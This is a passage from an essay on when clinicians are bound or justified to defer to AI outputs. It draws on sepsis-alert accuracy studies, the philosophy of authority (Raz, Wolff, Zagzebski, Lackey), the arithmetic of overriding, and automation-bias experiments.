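Fear of legal blame can bind a person to accept an AI output even when no employer requires it. A heart surgeon may want to operate although a model predicts a 20 percent chance that the patient will die. If the patient dies, the prediction will be in the record, and a malpractice lawyer may ask why the surgeon ignored it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 66 percent of the American public and 57 percent of physicians held the clinician responsible for an AI-assisted error. The survey suggests that surgeons can also expect blame for following bad advice, so fear of blame does not always push them to accept the output.

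Record-keeping can put pressure on a person to accept AI advice by making it look worse to depart from the advice than to follow it. Leivaditis and colleagues recommend that clinicians document their reasons whenever they depart materially from an AI recommendation. This helps the next doctor who reads the notes, but it also requires a surgeon who disagrees to justify her decision in writing before anyone has questioned it, while a colleague who agrees may write nothing.

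This pressure is usually neither coercion nor manipulation. Surgeons can be made to pay damages for careless treatment, whether or not the model advised it, but nobody threatens them with damages in order to make them accept the model's score. A hospital would be threatening them for that purpose if it announced that it would not defend any surgeon who departed from the model.

The belief that a system knows better also binds people to accept its output. Leivaditis and colleagues describe a study in which ten thoracic surgeons planned operations with and without AI-generated three-dimensional reconstructions of the lungs, across 140 cases. With the AI, the surgeons identified unusual anatomy 8 percent more accurately and made 41 percent fewer errors in identifying it. A surgeon who knows this and feels she ought to use the reconstruction is justified in deferring to it, because she is responding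 to evidence and to her duty to the patient. Leivaditis and colleagues also say that a surgeon who repeatedly ignores a well-validated system without a good reason may be as irresponsible as one who follows it uncritically.

A person can also feel bound to accept an AI output because of a false belief. A vendor that deliberately misled hospitals about a product's accuracy would be manipulating the people who relied on it. If the vendor honestly overestimated the accuracy, those people would be just as badly informed, but nobody would have manipulated them.

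Habit differs from the other cases because someone who accepts alerts automatically may feel no pressure. Suppose a nurse clicks "accept" on her thirtieth alert of the week without reading it, though she could have declined without penalty. Psychologists call the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking automation bias. In one experiment that Leivaditis and colleagues cite, it accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors clinicians still made with AI help. Accepting out of habit is neither coercion nor justified deference, but it could involve manipulation if a designer had exploited the nurse's inattention, say by placing the "accept" button where tired people click.

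Lack of time leaves some people with no workable alternative to accepting an output. Checking an alert properly means examining the patient, and a nurse with a full ward may have time to examine only a few of the patients the software flags. For the rest, the standard response is all she can manage. A shortage of time is not coercion by itself, since only people can coerce. But David Zimmerman, a philosopher who thinks offers can sometimes coerce, asks whether the person making the proposal is also keeping the other from something better. That question would apply to a hospital that cut its nursing staff and then presented the alert protocol as help, but not to one that could not recruit.

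Hospitals can also lack alternatives. Researchers testing the second version of a widely used sepsis model from Epic, an American medical-records company, wanted to run the old and new versions silently, with no alerts reaching staff. They could not, because the hospitals depended on the models for patient care.

### Being bound and feeling bound

A person can be bound to accept an AI output without feeling bound. For example, a new nurse might work at a hospital that disciplines staff for overriding alerts. If she trusts every alert and has never wanted to decline one, the rule limits what she can safely do but plays no part in her reasons for complying. By Nozick's sixth condition, the hospital is therefore not coercing her. It would begin to coerce her when she first disagreed with an alert and complied to stay out of trouble.

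A person can also feel bound without being bound, as Beebe did if UC Davis described its rules correctly. Whether anyone coerces such a person depends on where her belief came from. If a manager threatens to discipline nurses for overrides but doesn't intend to do it, he still coerces them as long as they believe him. If the nurses had instead picked up the idea from ward gossip, no one would be coercing them.

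Theorists disagree about how much the feeling should count. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a lecture handout on Wertheimer, explains that he recognised, alongside the statistical and moral baselines, a "phenomenological" one set by how a proposal seems to the person who receives it. Feinberg gives the feeling more weight, measuring coercion largely by how frightening the person finds the threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the troubling result that someone with a dire fear of being patted on the back could count as coerced by the threat of a pat.

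Overstating how bound people are can do harm. John Danaher, a philosopher Laitinen and Sahlgren quote with approval, writes of AI assistants that "we have no legal or moral compulsion to use it." He is right about someone choosing a music app, and Laitinen and Sahlgren add that treating users as helpless fails to respect their autonomy. An employer, however, can compel employees to use an AI system. But a manager or union official who exaggerates the penalties for overriding it also makes nurses feel more bound than they are.

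### Two ways of classifying the risks

Laitinen and Sahlgren list eight ways one person can violate another's autonomy. They use each one to derive a norm about what an AI system ought to be like, though other considerations can sometimes outweigh these norms.

| Violation | What happens between two people | What an AI system ought to be like |
|---|---|---|
| Direct interference | One physically prevents the other from doing something | It does not compromise her freedom to do it |
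| Coercion | One forces the other to do this and not that | It does not "quasi-coerce" her |
| Manipulation, indoctrination or deception | One shapes what the other values and wants | It does not manipulate, indoctrinate or deceive her |
| Nudging | One uses cues in the surroundings to tip the other's choice | Its operators can declare the cues openly if she asks |
| Paternalism | One decides for the other, for her own good | It does not interfere with her decisions about her own good |
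| Cognitive heteronomy | One willingly defers to the other and forms no judgement of her own | It supports her autonomy and discourages deference |
| Denial of autonomy | One treats the other as unable to govern herself, or as having no right to | It sends no message to that effect |
| Denial of preferred labels | One disregards how the other defines herself | It allows people to regard her as she defines herself |

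Heteronomy is the opposite of autonomy, and "cognitive heteronomy" here means that someone lets another's judgement replace her own. Of the eight cases, it is the only one in which the victim does something to herself rather than having it done to her by somebody else, which is why it fits the nurse who accepts alerts out of habit.

It does not fit everyone who defers. Laitinen and Sahlgren themselves say that handing a task to an AI system can be an autonomous act if the person does it deliberately and without coercion or manipulation, especially if it frees her for things she cares about more. This describes the surgeon who relies on lung reconstructions because she knows the evidence. A norm that designers should "discourage deference" is therefore too broad, since following it literally would mean discouraging her too. Laitinen and Sahlgren also endorse the idea that people should keep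 the power to "decide which decisions to take," which is closer to what matters. On Beebe's account, she had no such power over the blood test.

Fear of legal blame and lack of time are not in the table because it lists things people do to each other. Laitinen and Sahlgren treat resources such as money and information separately, as conditions that autonomy needs.

Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, divides AI's risks to autonomy into risks to authenticity and risks to agency. A person is authentic when her beliefs, values and motives are not the product of manipulation or distortion. The risks to authenticity that Prunkl lists are manipulation, deception, and the gradual adjustment of people's preferences to whatever options an algorithm shows them. Agency is the ability to act on those beliefs and values, which requires meaningful options. AI can damage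 agency by taking away opportunities or basic freedoms, by letting people lose the competence to decide, or by overruling them for their own good.

In Prunkl's scheme, Beebe and a nurse with no time to examine her patients both have complaints about agency, because each knows what she thinks but cannot act on it. Laitinen and Sahlgren's table separates the two cases, since only Beebe says that someone threatened her. The scheme is therefore better for working out what a person has lost, and the table is better for finding out who, if anyone, wronged her.

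Prunkl also argues that finding out whether a system manipulates its users requires asking whether they endorse their decisions after reflection, as well as observing what they do. The same applies to compliance with alerts. If nurses on two wards accept 95 percent of alerts, those on one ward may do so because they find the alerts convincing, and those on the other because they are afraid to reject them.

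### Why a nurse might obey an alert she thinks is false

A simple calculation shows how a penalty can lead a nurse to act against what she believes. Suppose an alert is right 12 percent of the time. If she complies with a false alert, she wastes some effort, a loss of 1 unit. If she overrides a true one, the hospital disciplines her, a loss of 100 units. She loses nothing by complying with a true alert or overriding a false one.

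- Expected cost of complying: 0.88 × 1 = 0.88
- Expected cost of overriding: 0.12 × 100 = 12

She complies, though she is 88 percent sure that the alert is false. In general, if *p* is the chance that the alert is right, she does better to comply whenever the penalty for a wrong override is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times the loss from complying needlessly. For an alert with a 12 percent chance of being right, that multiple is 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3. The hospital would have to cut the penalty from 100 units to about 7 before she would act on her own view.

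Her knowledge of the patient helps less than one might expect. Suppose she concludes from the patient's leukemia that the chance of sepsis is only 2 percent. Her expected loss is 0.98 if she complies and 2 if she overrides, so she still complies. With a penalty of 100, she would have to be more than 99 percent sure that the patient did not have sepsis to justify the risk of overriding. If she expects trouble even for a correct override, she has even more reason to comply.

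The same comparison can be made using harm to the patient instead of the nurse. A missed case could harm him far more than a needless test. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4 percent increase in mortality. If a needless test does him 1 unit of harm and a missed case does 100, the expected harm is again 0.88 units with the test and 12 without it, and this time the figures support the rule. A nurse who cared only about her patient would take the blood without any threat, even though the alert is usually wrong.

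So a nurse can't show that a rule is unreasonable by pointing out that most alerts are false. The rule goes wrong when her stakes differ from the patient's. Suppose a missed case would be only 5 times as bad for the patient as the needless procedure, perhaps because a doctor will see him within minutes. The expected harm to him is then 0.60 if she overrides and 0.88 if she complies, so overriding is better for him. But she still faces a penalty of 100, so she complies.

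The harm from complying can also change. Hart thought the fluids were dangerous. If unnecessary fluids would do his patient 50 units of harm, the expected harm is 44 from complying and 12 from overriding. The patient's interests now favour refusal, although the alert is as accurate, and missing sepsis as harmful, as before. This suggests that hospitals should not attach the same penalty to every step of a sepsis protocol. Wertheimer's first prong supports a similar conclusion, because it is much easier to argue that a nurse's duties include taking a blood sample she thinks pointless than that they include giving a treatment she has good reason to think dangerous.

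### How often is a sepsis alert right?

The 12 percent in the sum comes from a study of the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of American hospitals used. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model missed 1,709 of these, which leaves 843 that it caught, and it generated alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations in all. Sepsis therefore occurred in 12.1 percent of the hospitalisations with alerts (843 divided by 6,971). NEJM Clinician's summary of the study also gives 12 percent.

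Researchers also measure how often such models score a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled results covering 922,754 patients and found 0.65. A nurse who had relied on Epic's figures would have trusted the alerts too much.

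Epic objected that Michigan had not tuned the model and had set a low alert threshold. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company said this threshold would suit a rapid response team that wanted to cast a wide net, and that a higher one, with fewer false alarms, would be better for doctors and nurses. The threshold was within the range Epic had suggested. The choice of threshold matters for responsibility because whoever makes it also determines how often a nurse has to choose between her own judgement and the rule, even if that person has no role in discipline.

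The answer also depends on how far ahead one looks for sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that clinicians who responded to every high score would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours. At that rate, the nurse's calculation favors overriding instead. Her expected loss is 0.99 if she complies and 0.92 if she overrides, so even a penalty 100 times the loss from a needless test would not quite be enough to make her comply.

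An alert helps the patient mainly when it gives the staff new information. At Michigan, only 183 of the septic patients whom the model flagged had not received antibiotics in time, which is 2.6 percent of all hospitalisations with alerts. If an override hurts only those patients, compliance is worthwhile only when a missed case is at least about 37 times as bad as a needless test, instead of 7.3 times. Sepsis is so dangerous that a blood test may still be justified, but a costly or risky response might not be.

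Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems, each of which had first tuned the model to its own patients. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the new version was right about 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged, depending on the health system, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old version. At 26 percent, the ratio at which a nurse does better to comply falls from 7.3 to about 2.8. As the alerts get better, a smaller penalty is enough to make her comply, and the patient's interests also more readily support the rule.

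Most high scores are still false alarms over short periods. Only 2 to 4 percent were followed by sepsis within four hours, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that developed within twelve hours. As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations with a total of 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

Compliance may also make these figures look better than they are. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and they acknowledge that alerts may have prompted some of those orders. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small at these hospitals. The risk is greater where a rule obliges nurses to take cultures after every alert, because those cultures then count as part of the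 evidence that the alert was right.

Wong and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use bedside nurse screens to separate true alerts from false ones. A hospital could make the screen compulsory and leave the blood test to the nurse's judgement. Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that anyone who interferes with people for their own good should choose the least restrictive means that works. A sepsis rule interferes with the nurse for the patient's good, but the same requirement seems fair. With a compulsory screen, a patient with a false alert would have a few minutes of examination instead of a blood test. A nurse in Beebe's position could examine her patient, take account of his leukemia and decide whether to do the test.

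## Does deferring to a system that judges better reduce autonomy?

A professional who is free to reject an AI output may still follow it because she thinks the system judges better than she does. Suppose a radiologist sees nothing suspicious on a scan, but the software marks a tumour. No rule or threat forces her to order a biopsy, but she orders one because she knows the software is right more often than she is. She has deferred, meaning she has adopted the software's judgement in place of her own. Philosophers disagree about whether someone like her has given up autonomy or used it well, and they developed most of their arguments while writing about governments and human experts.

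### The duty to decide for oneself

Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, defined authority as the right to command and to be obeyed, where obeying means doing what a person says because he says it. A thief with a gun has power over his victim but no authority. Offering a good argument doesn't give the speaker authority either, because the listener acts on the argument rather than on the speaker's say-so.

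Wolff held that anyone with free will and reason has a duty to take responsibility for her actions. She has to gather facts, predict outcomes, criticise principles and make the final decision herself. She may take advice, but only if she has judged it to be good. On a sinking ship she may do what the captain says because confusion would be dangerous, but for the same reason she would follow a passenger whom everyone else was obeying. An autonomous person therefore never obeys anyone in the strict sense, and Wolff concluded that no state seems to have a right to her obedience.

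Wolff noticed that doctors raise the same difficulty. When he commits himself to whatever treatment his doctor prescribes, he counts this as giving up his autonomy in matters of health. He also thinks it reasonable, and wonders whether it is ever reasonable to do anything else in a world of technical expertise. This is a large concession, because if autonomy is everyone's primary obligation, as he says, it seems strange that sensible people should give it up whenever they fall ill.

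Wolff is more convincing about responsibility. Someone who lets another person decide for her is still responsible for what she then does, so the radiologist can't excuse a needless biopsy by saying that the software chose it. He also argues that a person can learn her moral obligations from others only as mathematicians learn from one another, by seeing for herself that an argument works, and not as people learn from an explorer, by believing his reports of places they will never see. The radiologist trusts the software as people trust an explorer, but only on a question of fact, so this comparison doesn't count against her. It would if she also let the software decide whether finding the tumour was worth the risk of the biopsy.

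### Raz's reply

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known answer to Wolff. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting her will to someone else's. His solution, the "service conception," is that authority is legitimate when it serves the people under it. In *The Service Conception*, Kirby (2017) finds three clear conditions in the theory. First, people must conform better to the reasons they already have by trying to follow the authority than by not trying. Second, the authority must base its directives on its own attempt to weigh those reasons. Third, acting on the right reasons must matter more in the case at hand than deciding for oneself.

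When all this holds, the directive replaces the person's own reasons. Say a hospital's senior clinicians have weighed the cost of needless blood tests against the danger of missed sepsis, and have told nurses to test every patient with certain signs. A nurse who accepts their authority does not weigh the instruction against the cost of the test, because the clinicians already counted that cost and she would be counting it twice. Raz calls the instruction an "exclusionary" reason, meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons.

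Raz denies that the nurse has lost her autonomy. He thinks the anarchist wrongly assumes that an autonomous person decides every issue on its merits. He compares following an authority to taking advice or using a technical device, because the person uses her own judgement in deciding to rely on it. Gur (2024) replies in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* that authority and autonomy still conflict, since one aspect of autonomy gives way to another. Gur seems to be right, but this need not trouble Raz much. The nurse still judges whom to follow but gives up her judgement about one blood test, and she may have good reason to do so.

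Raz's condition about deciding for oneself limits such deference. He thinks people partly create their own lives by choosing their projects, commitments and relationships. A dating service that predicted lasting marriages better than couples do would still have no authority to choose anyone's spouse. The condition protects patients far more than staff. A patient's choice between two treatments may shape the rest of her life, but a radiologist seems to gain only practice by finding a tumour herself.

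Raz later added that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Kirby explains that without this requirement, a person could conform to good reasons simply because she fears punishment, and her own judgement would play no part. A hospital that punished every override of an excellent system might improve its nurses' decisions, but it could not claim that they were relying on themselves. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, doubts that people can usually know what Raz requires them to know. This is a particular worry for users of AI. Hospitals that trusted Epic's published figures for its first sepsis model would have believed that it was much better at identifying sepsis than the Michigan researchers found.

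Another objection is that judging better does not give anyone the right to command. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that Raz offers "reasons of the wrong kind." A retired cardiologist visiting a friend in hospital may know more than the nurse on duty, and she may be wise to listen to him, but he can't give her orders. Similarly, the accuracy of a sepsis alert can give a nurse reason to believe that a patient has sepsis, but any duty to act on the alert comes from her hospital, which must justify that duty separately.

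### Replacing one's own beliefs

Raz's theory is about what people should do, whereas tumour-detection software mainly affects what they believe. Linda Zagzebski, an American philosopher, extended the theory to belief. Nobody can step outside their own mind to check whether their faculties work. Zagzebski (2017) therefore argues in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* that the only test of a belief is whether it survives conscientious reflection on everything else in one's mind. Being conscientious means using one's faculties as well as one can to get at the truth.

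Through such reflection, a person sometimes concludes that someone else is better placed to know. She may then treat him as an authority if she conscientiously judges that adopting his belief is more likely than working the matter out herself to give her a true belief, or one that will survive her reflection. Zagzebski set this out in *Epistemic Authority*. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on the book, she counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in this sense. Good radiology software would presumably qualify too.

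Zagzebski also adopts Raz's idea of replacement, which philosophers call preemption. Her example is a driver at a red light who treats the law as an authority. The driver knows that she is late and that a ticket would be expensive, but she stops only because the law requires it. On this view, the radiologist should likewise believe that there is a tumour because the software marked one, rather than weighing the mark against the clean appearance of the scan.

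The main argument for preemption concerns track records. Raz imagines someone who knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than he does, but only gives its view some extra weight. He will still sometimes follow his own judgment over the authority's, and in those cases he will keep making mistakes at his old, higher rate. Zagzebski cites experiments in which people and rats predict whether a light will flash green or red. If it flashes green 75 percent of the time, rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75 percent of the time. People choose green about 75 percent of the time, so they are right only about 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

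Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, objects that someone who replaced all her own reasons with an expert's judgment could not notice a bad expert. In Lackey's example, a pastor whom this person regards as a moral authority tells her that women are morally inferior to men. She could recognize the claim as outrageous only by using what else she knows about men and women, and preemption has put that knowledge out of use. Zagzebski had replied to this kind of worry with the example of a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. The patient trusts the doctor less than her own belief that this is too many, so she stops regarding him as an authority. Lackey answers that comparing the doctor's advice with what the patient already knows is weighing evidence, which preemption was supposed to replace.

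Lackey also worries about people who trust the wrong authority. Someone raised among white supremacists could conscientiously judge that her community's teachings survive her reflection best. If she later loses faith in them, she may have little evidence of her own, since she had no reason to gather any. Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, finds a problem even when the authority and the follower agree. If the radiologist sees a tumour and can explain why it is one, it would be odd for her to replace that explanation with the bare fact that the software found it too.

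Hexsel responds to Lackey by defending a narrower version of preemption, which allows people to rationally disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases. Both sides now accept that a person should usually follow a better judge but may sometimes refuse, and they disagree about when and why. A clinician working with an AI system can answer part of that question with simple arithmetic.

### When it pays to override a better judge

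Suppose a clinician answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time, and an AI system does so 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a case that fools one is no more likely than any other to fool the other. In 1,000 cases:

- both are right in 720 (0.8 × 0.9);
- only the AI is right in 180 (0.2 × 0.9);
- only the clinician is right in 80 (0.8 × 0.1);
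- both are wrong in 20 (0.2 × 0.1).

The clinician and the AI disagree in 260 cases (26 percent), and the AI is right in 180 of those (69 percent). The clinician's overall accuracy depends on what she does when they disagree.

| What she does when they disagree | Share of cases she gets right |
|---|---|
| Always overrides the AI | 80% |
| Overrides half the time, at random | 85% |
| Never overrides | 90% |
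| Overrides half of the AI's errors and a tenth of its correct answers | 92.2% |
| Overrides all of the AI's errors and nothing else | 98% |

The 92.2 percent comes from 900 correct answers, plus the 40 errors she catches (half of 80), minus the 18 correct answers she rejects (a tenth of 180). Overriding helps only if more than half of her overrides are right. Here, that means she must catch the AI's errors at more than 2.25 times (180/80) the rate at which she rejects its correct answers.

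Raz's argument is right about the case he explicitly assumed, in which the person has no other relevant information. Each override is then more likely to do harm than good, as the random overrides in the table show. Lackey argues that one could beat the rats by following the authority except when what it says is highly doubtful. She is right, but only about people whose doubts are a good guide to the authority's errors. The clinician believes that the AI is wrong in all 260 disagreements, and she is mistaken in 180 of them, so her disagreement alone is a poor reason to override. She needs a more specific reason, such as the dialysis catheter that Adam Hart saw on his patient in Nevada, which the software may not have taken into account.

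In practice, the AI's errors and the clinician's are seldom independent. If every case that fooled the AI also fooled the clinician, they would disagree in only 10 percent of cases, the AI would be right in all of those, and no override could help. If they were never wrong about the same case, they would disagree in 30 percent of cases, and perfect overriding would get every case right. An AI system trained on doctors' past diagnoses may well repeat some of their mistakes, which would leave fewer for a doctor to catch. So a hospital can't use two accuracy figures alone to decide how much freedom its staff should have to override the AI. It would have to find out how many overrides were right.

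### Can an AI system be an authority at all?

Some philosophers accept such comparisons of accuracy but deny that software can be an authority. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) uses Jäger's definition of authority. Roughly, an authority is much better placed than a particular person to reach some goal in some domain, such as forming true beliefs about scans. It is able and prepared to help her reach that goal, and she correctly believes that it is. This makes authority relative to a person, so a sepsis model might be an authority for a nurse in her first month but not for an oncology nurse with twenty years' experience.

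Lange, like the philosopher Rico Hauswald, thinks some AI systems might qualify as authorities, at least if authority depends on reliability and not on having beliefs. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, disagrees about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. He argues, among other things, that they cannot be authorities if they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, asking why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines."

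In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Facchini and Termine reject the idea that people could have a duty to rely on an AI system because its predictions are highly accurate. Expertise, they argue, requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. But they think a person who has properly integrated an AI system into her own work can form a "hybrid" agent with it that is both an expert and an authority. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026), Majszak and Sartori reply to a similar objection from Boisseau. They say the comparison with human experts was meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert, and in their view it can be such a source without being an expert.

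Much of this disagreement depends on what people want an authority for. If the radiologist only wants to know whether there is a tumour, the software just has to be reliable, and it matters little whether it understands anything. But patients also want someone who can answer their questions. Lackey describes Matilda, an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer purely because a competent colleague briefly told her so, without details. Matilda may know that the diagnosis is true, but Lackey argues that she should not assert it as an expert because she can't respond to questions or challenges. A doctor who passes on an unexplained AI diagnosis is in the same position. This is a good reason to deny that the software can replace the doctor, but not to doubt the diagnosis.

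Lange rejects preemption for AI and proposes that people treat its outputs as reasons to combine with their own. He thinks the usual objections to preemption are stronger for AI, partly because AI systems give few of the signs, such as hesitation, by which people notice that a human expert is struggling. On his account a user should withhold deference, or reconsider it, in four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
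- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise she should defer. Although Lange talks of combining reasons, this is close to preemption with a list of exceptions. It may be more useful to a busy clinician than an instruction to weigh everything. It also fits the arithmetic, because the exceptions cover cases where an override is more likely than usual to be right. Melissa Beebe, the nurse who drew blood after an alert she believed was false, had a reason of the fourth kind if the model had ignored her patient's leukemia. Lange concedes that few current systems will easily qualify as authorities, though he says some narrow medical-imaging systems come close.

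### A policy of deference and blind deference

Gerald Dworkin used the story of Ulysses to argue that a person can limit his own freedom autonomously. The Sirens' song lures sailors onto the rocks, so Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore any later order to release him. When he hears the song he demands to be let go, and the crew refuse. Dworkin thought the crew were respecting Ulysses' autonomy, because the plan was his own and he regarded the desire to steer towards the Sirens as alien to him.

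A clinician could bind herself for a similar reason. Suppose she finds from her record that only a third of her overrides were right. She resolves that, for one type of scan, she will follow the software unless a colleague shares her doubts. She will sometimes follow it even when she feels sure it is wrong. She has stopped exercising her own judgement on those scans, but she is following a policy that she chose for her own reasons and can give up if the evidence changes. It is hard to see why this should make her less autonomous as a doctor.

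A nurse who clicks "accept" without reading the alert might make the same decisions all week as a clinician with a policy of deferring. But if an update made the software worse, the clinician would have reason to check it and stop deferring, because she knows her reasons for deferring in the first place. The nurse has never asked whether she should trust the system, and she would probably carry on as before. The clinician's deference can also become like the nurse's. Lange warns that experts who consistently defer may lose the skill they need to check an AI's recommendations, and a clinician who had lost it could no longer tell whether her policy still made sense.

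The comparison with Ulysses has limits. Ulysses learned nothing new about the rocks from the Sirens' song, so he lost nothing by having his crew ignore what he wanted once he heard it. Hart learned something important about his patient from the catheter, and a policy requiring him to disregard it would have been bad even if he had written it himself. Beebe's case differs because Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him up, whereas by her account the hospital made the rule. Even if she accepted its protocols when she took the job, her reason was not that she had seen how often she was wrong.

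### When the question is one of values

These calculations work only if someone can find out which answers were right. A biopsy can usually show whether there was a tumour, but no test can show whether an eighty-year-old should spend her last good months having chemotherapy. Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who points out that we have no independent check for moral expertise. Without one, nobody can compile a track record on which to base an argument.

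It still sometimes makes sense to defer on a moral question. Lackey, when setting out the argument for preemption, imagines that she is bad at recognising sexism and knows that a colleague is excellent at it. If she weighed the colleague's view against her own, her sexism might distort the weighing. This is a good reply to Wolff, who allowed people to learn morality only from arguments they could assess for themselves. But Lackey could hardly know that her colleague was excellent unless she could recognise, perhaps after an explanation, that the colleague had sometimes been right before. Someone who wanted to rely on an AI system's moral advice would need the same kind of evidence.

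Even an accuracy figure involves a value judgement, because it gives a missed disease and a false alarm equal weight. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have a disease. The AI misses 8 of them and wrongly flags 2 healthy patients, so it is right 90 percent of the time. The clinician misses 2 and wrongly flags 18, so she is right 80 percent of the time. If a missed case is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm, she does less harm than the AI. More data would help predict what happens to patients after each kind of error, but someone still has to decide how much those outcomes matter. Raz would add that, in matters like their own treatment, it may be better for patients to decide for themselves even if someone else would choose more wisely.

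AI executives argued about a much larger version of this question in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters again argue from track records, saying that once self-driving cars are statistically safer than human drivers, people should drive far less. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

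Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) in Newsweek. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which greater efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. He also accused Axios of blurring the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

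The executives' stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggests. Mills also quotes Amodei as expecting "many cases where we do want to stay in charge," including some where AI would decide better. This roughly matches Raz's condition that some matters are better decided by oneself. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is clear enough for driving, but many decisions fall in between. For example, choosing the score at which a hospital's software flags a patient for sepsis seems like a technical task that the hospital could hand to an AI system, but the choice also determines how many patients without sepsis will have blood drawn for each case the hospital catches early.

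## How often do people accept AI output against their own judgement?

There is no good general figure, because most researchers have shown people a wrong AI answer and counted how many end up giving it. That count also includes people who never formed a view of their own and people who sincerely changed their minds. Melissa Beebe, the California nurse who drew blood after a sepsis alert, complied while still believing the alert was false. The National Nurses United survey, in which 24 percent of nurses reported something similar, comes closest to counting cases like hers. The experiments are better controlled, but they mostly show how easily AI changes what professionals think.

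### Wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues clearly demonstrated the bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product but the researchers had made up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

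Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3 to 24.8 percent among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The figures don't show what each radiologist would have said alone, so we can't tell how many gave up a correct opinion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure unaided accuracy. Wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline.

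Some of what looks like deference to AI may be deference to advice from any source. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate whichever label it carried.

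Language models can mislead even doctors who have learned to check them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the group with error-free recommendations. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases would have been about 23 points lower.

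Nobody required these physicians to look at the recommendations, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent did. A professional can follow bad advice without any rule, threat or supervisor making them do so, so it is risky to infer pressure just because someone made a mistake by following a system.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light probably helped because it marked which answers to doubt, whereas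 a general warning applies equally to all of them. But the light was also based on AI output, so a physician who simply follows it is still deferring to AI.

### Doctors who answered first

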